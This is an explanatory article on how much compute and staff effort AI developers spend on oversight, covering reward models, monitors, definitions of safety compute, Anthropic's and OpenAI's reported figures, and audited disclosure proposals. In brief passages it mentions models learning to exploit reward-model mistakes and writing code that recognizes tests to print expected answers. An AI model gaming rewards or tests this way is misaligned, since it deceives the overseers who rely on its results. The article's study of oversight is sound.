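# How much compute and labor goes to overseeing AI systems, and how the cost grows with capability

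## What oversight of AI systems is and what it consumes

Oversight of an AI system is the work of checking, correcting or constraining what the system does, during both training and use. People do some of this work, such as rating a model's answers for pay or reading conversations that software has flagged, and other AI models do a growing share. Oversight therefore requires computing time, money for annotators and the developer's staff time, in proportions that change considerably over the life of a model.

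Oversight is closely related to safety research, which is the search for ways to make models safer or easier to oversee, such as a new test for deception. Oversight is the work of running the checks, such as using that test on each new model.

### From first experiments to daily use

A general-purpose language model can answer questions and write computer code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped prepare, divides the work of developing such a model into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. In practice the stages overlap.

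Before the main training run, a developer spends computing power, or compute, on experiments at various scales, on synthetic data and on models that it never releases (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Overseeing this early work takes mostly staff time, as researchers read code and check whether results are real. AI agents now write much of the code and run many of the experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents could free researchers to do more checking, but also that agents work faster than people and so produce more code, experiments and decisions to review.

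Next, the company's staff and data workers collect and clean the training text and build filters that remove harmful material or dangerous knowledge. People decide what each filter should catch, and chips then run it over the whole collection.

Pretraining comes next. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next piece of text a little better. Bengio and colleagues say this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers watch the run mainly for technical faults, and nobody is yet rating the model's answers, so pretraining can add a great deal to a developer's total compute but almost nothing to the compute used for oversight.

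Post-training turns the resulting base model into something people can use. The company may begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers written by annotators and other models. It then moves to reinforcement learning, which *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes as a loop. In each round, the model generates answers, something evaluates them (this is where oversight enters), and an algorithm uses the scores to update the weights.

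In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on human judgments. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The company collects many such comparisons and uses them to train a second network, the reward model, which scores any answer. In the usual formula, if answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73 percent. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) sets out the full objective, which also penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy of the model to keep training stable.

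RLHF uses human labor to train a reward model, which then uses compute to judge answers. The company pays an annotator for each comparison, but once the reward model is trained, scoring another answer costs only chip time. The labor cost depends on how many comparisons it takes to train an accurate reward model, and the compute cost depends on how many answers the company wants scored. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places RLHF within a wider family of preference methods, some of which train the language model directly on the comparisons. Those methods still need annotators but have no reward model to run.

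For mathematics and code, the company can often do without both. A short program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs the code to test it. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) counts the absence of a reward model as an advantage in itself, because a model in training can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. The checking can take very little compute. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which documents the training of two small models, reports about eleven seconds of reward computation over 150 steps of an early reinforcement stage. Yet the reinforcement work as a whole took 1,697 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour), against 327 for continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training together. Much of the time went to generating answers, and hardly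 any to checking them. Estimates of the compute used for feedback therefore depend heavily on whether they include generating the answers.

Many tasks have no answer key but are not wholly a matter of taste. For a legal summary, an expert can write a rubric listing the points a good summary should cover, and an AI model can grade each attempt against it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested whether inexpensive AI graders of this kind were good enough to provide training rewards, and concluded that they were.

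An AI model that judges another model's output, or points out its faults, is a critic. A reward model is a critic that returns only a number; others explain their objections in words. (The literature on reinforcement learning also uses "critic" for a component of one common algorithm, proximal policy optimization, that estimates how much reward to expect. That component helps the arithmetic of training and is not a form of oversight.)

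The company tests the model between rounds of post-training. Bengio and colleagues describe developers alternating between post-training and testing until the results meet the specification. Staff design the tests and interpret the results, and running the model on the tests uses compute.

After training, the model goes into service. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and it happens every time a customer asks a question. (Generating answers during reinforcement learning is technically inference too, but it serves training rather than customers.) The company builds a product around the model, and that product often includes a monitor, which is an AI model or simpler classifier that reads the inputs, outputs or actions of the system in use and flags or blocks some of them.

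Suppose a user asks a model for a poison recipe. During training, a critic gives a low score to any answer that contains the recipe, and the low score changes the model. In live use, a monitor blocks the answer or sends the conversation to a reviewer, without changing the model. The same network could do either job, but the cost of a critic grows with the amount of training, while the cost of a monitor grows with the amount of use and continues for as long as the company has customers.

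Monitors also create work for people, since even a low rate of escalation to human review can require a team of reviewers. If a service has 100 million conversations a day and its monitor escalates one in 100,000, people have 1,000 conversations to review each day. At five minutes each, that takes about 83 hours, or the working day of ten or eleven reviewers.

A check at one stage usually doesn't make checks at other stages redundant. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on risk management, developers now combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage if any one of them fails. Each safeguard adds to the total compute and labor. Developers then use what they learn from users and reviewers for further fine-tuning, which requires another round of feedback.

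### Operations, GPU-hours and dollars

The share of a company's compute that goes to oversight can be measured in arithmetic operations (the additions and multiplications that chips perform), GPU-hours, or money. The choice of unit can make the share several times larger or smaller.

*RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model with 14 billion parameters (its adjustable weights) was trained on 32 chips while a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, judged its answers. Writing the answers took 71 percent of the time in each training step, judging them took 7 percent, and updating the weights took 22 percent. If each step occupies all the chips from start to finish, those are also the shares of GPU-hours.

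The number of operations can be estimated from the standard rule of thumb that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes, and about six for each token it trains on. Writing therefore takes 28 billion operations per token, judging 14 billion and updating 84 billion, assuming the judge reads each answer once and replies briefly. The table compares the resulting shares of operations with the measured shares. Its last column adds a hypothetical price by assuming that the judge runs on older chips that rent for half as much.

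| Part of the training step | Share of operations | Share of GPU-hours | Share of chip spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing answers | 22% | 71% | 74% |
| Judging answers | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| Updating the weights | 67% | 22% | 23% |

*Shares are rounded and may not add up to 100.*

The judge accounts for 11 percent of the total when the same work is measured in operations, but 4 percent when it is measured in GPU-hours. Most of this gap arises because language models write one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each token. *SortedRL* (2026) explains that memory speed therefore limits the work more than arithmetic speed does. A judge that mostly reads can process many tokens at once, so it does more arithmetic per GPU-hour.

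Waiting widens the gap between GPU-hours and operation counts, because only GPU-hours include the time chips spend idle or working inefficiently. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the longest answers were at least 25 times the typical length, and chips that had finished their short answers sat idle until the long ones were done. *TIDE* (2026) puts the loss from idle and inefficient chip time at 17 to 40 percent of the GPU-hours in each step, on the workloads it measured.

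A fixed conversion rate between the two units would not solve the problem. Gholipour and colleagues collect measurements in which writing answers takes from 49 percent to more than 90 percent of a training step, depending largely on their length.

GPU-hours on different chips are not directly comparable, because a new chip does more computation in an hour than an old one. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a public reporting system in which each AI company would log its GPU-hours by type of chip, convert them all to a common type such as Nvidia's H100, publish the conversion ratios, and list idle chips separately. GPU-hours are probably the most practical unit for comparing uses of compute within a company, because they are what the company has to allocate.

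Only a measure in money can include people's work. Suppose that, in the example above, the chips for a stretch of training cost $96.50, including $3.50 for the judge, and that the company also paid $20 to the experts who wrote the judge's rubrics. Oversight then costs $23.50 out of $116.50, or 20 percent, compared with 4 percent when only chips are counted. But the dollar figure can change for reasons unrelated to oversight. If the rent of a chip halves, the chip bill halves too, although the same checks have taken place.

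### Why anyone wants the fraction

Total spending on oversight, in dollars or GPU-hours, mostly reflects the size of the company. Dividing it by the company's total spending lets readers compare a large developer with a small one, or a developer with itself a year earlier. The resulting share also reflects a choice about how to allocate resources. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats capability research, safety research and customer service as competing uses of the same chips, so more for one means less for the others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it reports how it allocates compute and how well it oversees its AI agents to give the public, third parties and governments visibility.

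Fractions also make it possible to test a company's promise to limit the compute it spends on making models more capable, or to spend more on safety. Outsiders can't tell from the models a company releases whether it has kept such a promise. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that regular reports, checked by independent auditors, would let a company credibly show what percentage of its compute goes to AI research and development. But the percentage means little if each company uses its own definition of that work. For this reason, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, call for a standard definition that still works when companies are willing to relabel what they do.

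The remaining reason is to see whether oversight keeps pace with the systems being overseen. Chan and colleagues use "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that AI development needs and the oversight it gets. They warn that having staff and tools for oversight does not guarantee that a company uses them, since it may skip checks to save money or through negligence. The share of spending that goes to oversight has the same weakness, and changes in it are ambiguous. A fall could mean that the company is neglecting its checks, that checks have become cheaper, or that the models are making fewer mistakes.

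The cost of oversight grows sublinearly if it rises by a smaller percentage than capability does as models improve (in economists' terms, if its elasticity is below 1). For example, if a measure of capability doubles and the cost of adequate oversight rises from $10 million to $15 million, growth is sublinear. A rise to $20 million would match the growth in capability, and a rise to $30 million would exceed it.

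## Deciding what counts as oversight and what total to divide by

Every estimate of the share of resources that goes to oversight depends on which work is counted and which total it is divided by. Depending on these choices, a company can arrive at 4 percent or 24 percent without changing how it uses its chips.

### Narrow, middle and broad definitions

The narrow definition covers only safety research. It includes the chips and salaries that go into developing a new check, but not those that go into running it afterwards.

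The middle definition adds the checks themselves if their main purpose is safety. It includes monitors, tests of new models before release, and the people who read what the monitors flag.

The broad definition also includes mixed-purpose work, which makes a model both safer and more capable. Much of post-training does both, and several common activities are hard to classify.

Preference training is the clearest example of mixed-purpose work. An annotator who marks the better of two answers may be rewarding accuracy, clarity, tact or harmlessness, often all at once. Nobody can split that comparison into a safety part and a capability part, so preference training belongs only in the broad definition. Even there, an estimator has to decide how much of the training to count. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a whole training step took about 14 times as long as the judging within it. Counting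 only the judging is closer to what oversight means, because the company would have to generate answers and update weights in any reinforcement learning, whatever it rewarded.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, is safety research when the aim is to detect deception or explain dangerous behavior, so it usually fits the narrow definition. A team that uses the same methods to learn why a model is bad at long division is doing capability research. Once a company runs a finished interpretability tool on every new model, the compute and labor needed to run it belong in the middle definition with the other tests.

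Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Inventing such a test is safety research, while running it is an evaluation and so falls under the middle definition. Testers need to see the model at its best, so they may give it tools or extra training. What they learn can also help the company build a better product, which makes the work awkward to classify.

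Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as one for a poison recipe. If it is a separate training stage with no other aim, it fits the middle definition, because it only constrains the model. But companies also want the model to answer a nurse who asks about an overdose, and the examples that teach it when to refuse also teach it when to help. If a company mixes those examples into its general post-training, refusal training becomes mixed-purpose work, and its compute and labor are hard to separate from the rest.

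Grading coding tasks is the hardest case to classify. A program that runs the model's code against a set of tests is literally overseeing the model's output, but the company runs it to make the model better at programming, so it belongs in the broad definition if anywhere. The case for including it is stronger when the grader also looks for cheating, such as code that recognizes the test and prints the expected answer, because a model that learns not to cheat is both more useful and easier to trust. Including plain pass-or-fail tests would likely make the broad figure rise whenever the company trains more on code. The choice hardly matters when the grader is a short program, because the checking takes so little compute, but it can matter a lot when the grader is a large model.

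### Starting from capability research

Some researchers define capability research rather than safety work, which is then part of whatever is left over. Westover and Sheffield did this in November 2026, intending the definition for a law or voluntary commitment that restricts how much compute companies use to make models more capable. They call the restricted work "capabilities activities".

Their definition has to meet three requirements. A large cut in compute for capabilities activities should greatly slow AI progress. This should hold even if companies rename or rearrange their work to escape the label. The rules should also be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to apply them, even when they disagree about how much an activity helps capabilities.

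Westover and Sheffield point out that a very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity, meets all three. They want a more complicated one because a narrower definition lets companies put their remaining compute into safety, and because access for outside users spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. So they make exceptions, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If the boundary proves hard to apply, they suggest that dropping one or both of those exceptions would make it easier.

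In doubtful cases they prefer false positives, meaning they would rather label harmless work as capabilities work than exempt work that speeds up AI progress. This makes sense for a rule that companies have a motive to get around. If the rule wrongly covers an interpretability project, that project has to compete for a restricted pool of compute, and some safety research may not happen. But if the rule wrongly exempts a method of producing training data, every company has a reason to move compute into that method, and the error grows until the restriction has little effect.

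Dean and Larsen use a similar definition in their proposal for public compute reports. They count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if the work also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of this. They concede that there are many edge cases, but think the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can get large capability gains from compute that falls outside it.

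Under that rule, no mixed-purpose work counts toward safety. Even filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training text could count as capability work if the filter also improves data quality.

Caution suits a restriction on compute, but it leads to an undercount when measuring oversight, because each false positive removes some oversight from the total. If a company gives 6 percent of its compute to safety research, and a third of that research also helps capabilities a little, a strict rule yields 4 percent. The strict figure is best read as a floor, but a company can't easily inflate it by relabeling other work as safety research, as it could under the broad definition.

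Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible, however the rules classify them. That is reasonable for restricting compute, but it would badly distort an estimate of effort. If twenty people spend a week reading an AI agent's logs, they use almost no GPU-hours, but the company still pays for twenty person-weeks of work.

### Final training runs

The final training run, which includes both pretraining and post-training, produces the released model. It accounts for only a small part of development costs, but it is a tempting denominator because outsiders can often estimate it from what a company publishes about the model. In March 2026 Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated the share of three companies' research compute spending that went to final runs.

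| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and their spending totals come from the listing documents. The OpenAI total is an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models that the company released one quarter later, because companies pay for compute months before a model appears. They then converted the arithmetic operations in each final run into dollars:

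cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. At 25 percent utilization, a run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 1.12 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs about $2.2 million.

Nobody outside the companies knows the actual utilization or price. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining and $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, and used 50,000 random draws to test how much the results varied. Across those ranges, the example run costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. Utilization is even more uncertain for reinforcement learning. The article gives a range of 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix.

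MiniMax's share depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That is a lower bound because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but left its experiments in the denominator. Z.ai's total includes fees to outside computing providers but omits the cost of hardware the company owns.

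All three percentages are also shares of spending. Experiments tend to waste more chip time than final runs, through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs would make up a larger share of operations than of spending. If OpenAI's final runs used chips twice as efficiently as the rest of its research, their 9.6 percent of spending would be about 17.5 percent of operations.

None of this seriously weakens the main finding that most research compute goes to something other than the final run. That finding makes the final run a poor yardstick for oversight. Suppose two companies each spend 1 percent of their research compute on safety research, one with OpenAI's spending pattern and one with MiniMax's. Safety research would then equal 10.4 percent of the first company's compute for final runs and 4.4 percent of the second's. The difference may only show that a company behind the leaders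 can learn from them and skip some experiments, although Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle that. Most safety research also takes place outside the final run, so the result isn't really a share and could exceed 100 percent.

Pretraining compute alone is an even worse total to divide by. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, puts pretraining at 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers have since come to rely heavily on synthetic data, reward models and post-training for reasoning, all of which can use significant compute, so a ratio of oversight to pretraining compute from that time isn't comparable with one from today.

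### Research compute, all compute and total spending

Research compute is the natural total to divide safety research compute by, because safety and capability researchers compete for the same chips. It covers experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and final training runs, but not the chips that serve customers, so it is the wrong total for monitors that read customers' conversations.

All compute includes those chips and usually the idle ones. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If $5 billion of that went to research, then 1 percent of research compute was about 0.7 percent of all compute. This denominator can also grow fast. OpenAI's reported bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion, so if a safety team's compute budget had stayed level, its share would have fallen by more than half.

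Which chips belong in the total is sometimes unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, and cloud companies also sell access to their models. Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, but before 2026 OpenAI did not. Epoch AI follows each company's own accounting, and estimates that this choice may change its compute figures by around 10 to 25 percent. Two companies with identical products and safety teams could therefore report different shares of compute used for oversight.

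The total is harder to choose for Google and Meta, because they use AI chips for many things besides developing and running general-purpose models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Much of that serves outside customers, and some of the rest runs recommendation systems. The article's best guess is that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, uses slightly under half of the total. Dividing DeepMind's oversight compute by all of Google's AI compute would therefore give less than half the share that dividing by DeepMind's own compute would.

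Total spending includes salaries and annotation as well as compute. Anthropic has cautioned that safety research's share of compute doesn't represent the whole effort, because safety research usually takes less compute than training frontier models, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. For example, if a company spends $700 million on compute and $300 million on staff and annotation, and safety research takes 2 percent of the first and 15 percent of the second, it costs $14 million plus $45 million. That is $59 million, or 5.9 percent of total spending.

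Dividing by total spending is a problem because it includes a lot besides research and computing. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of revenue from selling its models, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Including such payments lowers the oversight share, even though they don't affect how carefully anyone checks the models.

### A worked example

Dean and Larsen published their proposal through the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The proposal includes a sample report with illustrative figures for an imaginary company. Serving customers takes 19 percent of the company's compute, safeguard classifiers (monitors that look for misuse) 4 percent, capability research 64 percent and other research 4 percent. Another 7 percent is idle, which covers spare machines, downtime and new equipment not yet in use. The remaining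 2 percent also serves customers but feeds back into training.

Dean and Larsen equate the other research with safety research. On that reading, safety research takes 4 of the 68 points that go to research, or about 6 percent of research compute, and 4 percent of all compute. Safety research and the classifiers together take 8 of the 93 points that are not idle, or about 9 percent of non-idle compute. The table also shows two broad estimates, which assume that a tenth or a quarter of capability research is mixed-purpose work.

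| What counts as oversight | Share of research compute | Share of all compute | Share of non-idle compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: safety research | 5.9% | 4% | 4.3% |
| Middle: plus safeguard classifiers | n/a | 8% | 8.6% |
| Broad: plus a tenth of capability research | n/a | 14.4% | 15.5% |
| Broad: plus a quarter of capability research | n/a | 24% | 25.8% |

The first column stops after one row because the classifiers run outside research compute. Dividing 8 by 68 would give 12 percent, but half of the 8 is not part of the 68. Leaving out idle chips makes only a small difference here. It would matter more for a company that had just installed many new machines, because its oversight share of all compute would dip until those machines were in use.

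The narrow row may include work that falls outside the narrow definition. Dean and Larsen define the other research by its minimal effect on capabilities, so it could include product work that does nothing for safety. They also count evaluations as internal use of models, which they divide between capabilities and safety, so some of the 4 points may go to running tests that belong in the middle definition.

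The broad rows depend on a number that the sample report doesn't contain, because Dean and Larsen's rule counts all mixed-purpose work as capabilities. Reclassifying a tenth of the capability research as oversight adds 6.4 points to the oversight total, more than all the safeguard classifiers combined.

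## Reading and checking what companies report about safety compute

Real disclosures contain much less than Dean and Larsen's sample report. Anthropic is the only leading developer known to have published a measured share of compute for safety research, and its figure covers a single week. OpenAI promised safety research a share of compute in 2023, but public information about the outcome comes from journalists.

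### Anthropic's figure for one week in July 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research its own models perform, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. According to IT之家, Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development from July 13 to July 20, 2026 went to safety research.

Anthropic's 6 percent figure for safety research is a share of its AI research compute rather than its total compute. Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, is a detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum. It introduces the measurement as safety research's share of total compute, but then gives the 6 percent as a share of AI research compute. If research used 70 percent of Anthropic's compute that week, safety research used 4.2 percent of the total.

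Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because it doesn't count mixed-purpose work as safety research and leaves out the compute that runs safety classifiers. Excluding mixed-purpose work could matter a lot. If such work used a twentieth of the other 94 percent of research compute, including it would raise the share from 6 percent to 10.7 percent.

Even with a strict definition, the estimate could be too high. Someone at Anthropic, or some software, had to decide which jobs were safety research, and any capability project mislabeled as safety research would raise the figure. Outsiders can't tell how often that happened.

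A single large training run can also distort one week's figures. Suppose that safety research normally uses 6 out of 100 units of research compute, and that one training run uses 40. If the run finishes and its chips go to serving customers, the safety share rises to 6 out of 60, or 10 percent, even though the safety work hasn't changed. Figures for more weeks would show whether July 13 to 20 was typical. Anthropic has said that it hopes to keep publishing such data and expects the numbers to shift if AI companies agree to slow down together.

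Anthropic also gave a figure of 12 percent, which readers have interpreted in two incompatible ways. IT之家 and Park interpret it as safety research's share of the compute used for AI-driven research (research led by AI models). *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, a short EconoTimes news item from October 2026, treats it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute.

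Arithmetic alone can't show which reading is correct. On the reading by IT之家 and Park, AI-driven research can take up at most half of research compute, since 12 percent of anything more than half would exceed the 6 percent that all safety research receives. If AI-driven research took a quarter of research compute, AI-driven safety research would account for 3 of safety's 6 percentage points. The other 3 points would come from the remaining three quarters of research compute, making safety's share of that portion 4 percent. Safety researchers would then be relying on AI agents much more heavily than their colleagues do. On EconoTimes' reading, the 12 percent figure has nothing to do with safety research.

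The first reading has somewhat better support, because IT之家 and Park both published detailed summaries within about a day of Anthropic's release, and they agree. But EconoTimes mentions that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company considering such a limit would naturally measure how much those agents use now. Because the meaning of the 12 percent is in doubt, estimates of the safety share should leave it out. The doubt doesn't affect the 6 percent, which all three accounts agree on.

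### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, quotes the commitment OpenAI made when it announced the team: “20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years.”

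The words "to date" mean that the promised share is measured against the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. A company whose computing power grows quickly could keep such a promise while giving the team a shrinking share of its chips. "Secured" is also vague, since it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered or reserved but could not yet use.

The schedule was even less clear. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. The table compares these readings for an imaginary company that had secured 100 units of compute a year when it made the promise and then doubles its total every year.

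| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| 5 percent each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| 2 percent for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 1.3% |
| *The company's total compute* | *100* | *200* | *400* | *800* | |

Even on the most generous reading, the team gets about 5 percent of the compute the company uses over the whole period. Doubling every year is a reasonable assumption for OpenAI, whose reported cloud bill more than doubled between 2024 and 2025.

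In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other work. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left the company. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It had drawn on the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but according to these sources, senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests.

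Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people who worked with a research team may well have thought it deserved more chips. The sources also disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, while another said it had been there from the beginning. But they all agreed on the main point, and Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

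OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X that they were grateful for his work and that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. The parts Kahn quotes contain no figure for compute. OpenAI had the budget records and could have rebutted the story with a single number, so its silence makes the sources' account more believable.

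In April 2026 The New Yorker put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent. If OpenAI promised 20 percent each year, that is between a twentieth and a tenth of the promised amount. On the slowest of the three schedules, though, the team should have received 1 or 2 percent in its first year, so OpenAI could have argued that it was on track. After the company disbanded the team with more than three years of the commitment left, that argument would work only if OpenAI had given the remaining compute to other people doing the same research.

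This 1 to 2 percent is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent. OpenAI's figure covers one team working on one problem, while Anthropic's covers all the work it classed as safety research. The figures are also more than two years apart and probably use different denominators. Anthropic may still have devoted a larger share to safety, but the three- to sixfold gap between the figures is a poor estimate of the difference.

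### Developers that have published no figure

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published the share of their compute that goes to safety research, and neither has any Chinese developer. These companies may do a good deal of safety research or very little.

Their financial accounts don't supply the missing figures. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, the three companies for which it found enough data. It sorts their operating expenses into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no category for safety, and it could not separate out staff for Anthropic. MiniMax and Z.ai give research totals in their listing documents, and 1 percent of those would be about $1.4 million and $2.2 million a year, respectively. The breakdown doesn't show whether either company spends more or less than that on safety research.

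More detailed standard financial accounts wouldn't help much, because they classify spending by what a company buys. An hour on a rented chip costs the same whether a researcher uses it to test a model for deception or to train a better chatbot. Calculating the share spent on safety requires knowing what each chip was used for.

### From chip logs to a published share

Two proposals from the AI Futures Project in November 2026 describe how companies could collect that information and let others check it. On November 10, Lifland argued for regular audited reports, or "verified compute allocation disclosures", ideally backed by a government. A week later, Dean and Larsen published a procedure for producing them. Their aim is to verify that companies are slowing down AI development, but the same records would also show what share of compute goes to safety.

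The procedure starts with a database in which each company would log all the compute it uses, in GPU-hours. The entry for a research job would record who owns the job, which type of chip it ran on and when, and what code and datasets it used. The entry would also link to the AI agent that started the job, if any, and to any jobs or agents that the job started. Without those links, an auditor could lose track of work that one agent hands to another.

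Each entry for inference would list the account, the model and the number of tokens. It would also include a transcript unless the user has a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the company does not keep the user's data. For customers' use, the log would also show whether the output is used for training, since a company could otherwise record the production of training data as customer service.

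Monitors have their own type of entry, which identifies the workload each one covers. An auditor could divide a monitor's GPU-hours by those of that workload to find how much compute the monitoring adds.

The company then converts its hours to hours on a single type of chip, which can change the safety share a lot if safety researchers tend to use older chips. In the made-up log below, an hour on the newer chip counts as 2.5 hours on an H100.

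| Research workload | Type of chip | Hours logged | Hours after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety experiments | H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Capability experiments | H100 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Training a new model | Newer chip | 60,000 | 150,000 |
| *Total* | | *100,000* | *190,000* |

Safety experiments take 10 percent of the logged hours but only 5.3 percent after conversion. The share would be 6.3 percent with a ratio of 2 and 4.5 percent with a ratio of 3. No single ratio is right for every job, because a new chip may improve on an old one more in arithmetic than in memory speed. A company could therefore pick a defensible ratio that also raises its reported safety share, so Dean and Larsen have good reason to want the ratios in the published report.

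AI models and people then classify the work. Dean and Larsen's strict rule for mixed-purpose work can lower the safety share further. If 3,000 of the 10,000 hours of safety experiments went into a safety filter that also improved the training data, those hours would count as capability work, and the safety share would fall from 5.3 to 3.7 percent.

Park suggests a way to check this step for Anthropic's figure. The company would publish its definitions along with its results, and outsiders would rerun its classifier on random samples of the work. The sample needn't be enormous. If an auditor draws n GPU-hours at random and the true safety share is p, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about

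1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a share of 6 percent, a sample of 1,000 GPU-hours gives a margin of about 1.5 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 gives about half a point. These margins account only for sampling error. Rerunning the same classifier shows whether the company applied it as described, but if the definition behind it is too loose, the second result will be wrong in the same way as the first. The definitions therefore have to be public, and somebody should also read part of the sample and classify it independently.

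The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, and this estimate is one place it could hide work. A company with 100,000 identical chips has 16.8 million GPU-hours available in a week. If its logs account for 15.6 million, it must explain the other 1.2 million, which is equivalent to about 7,100 chips running all week. Some of those chips may really have been idle, but an auditor who accepts that explanation without checking could miss a research program larger than the company's entire safety effort.

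Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results at regular intervals, such as every two weeks. Each report would give the overall allocation, the method behind it, the discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve and an estimate of the error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company classed as something other than capability work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

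Thirty projects is a small sample, but it would catch large-scale mislabeling. If a tenth of the compute under that heading went to capability research, the chance that all 30 projects would be genuine safety research is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. If only a twentieth did, the chance would be 21 percent, so small-scale mislabeling could easily go undetected. The method also depends on readers recognizing capability work from the company's own description of it. It can't detect safety research that the company has wrongly filed under capability research, because that research would never be in the sample.

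To discourage false reports, Dean and Larsen want companies to include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires from large AI developers. They want it moved as soon as possible to a document where misreporting carries real legal liability, such as a company's financial disclosures.

### What an audit could miss

In the last step, an outside auditor checks the report. Lifland divides this job into two parts, confirming that the compute the auditor can see is doing what the company claims, and confirming that the company isn't using other compute that the auditor can't see. The second part is necessary because a company could do research on chips missing from its inventory or with another company's models.

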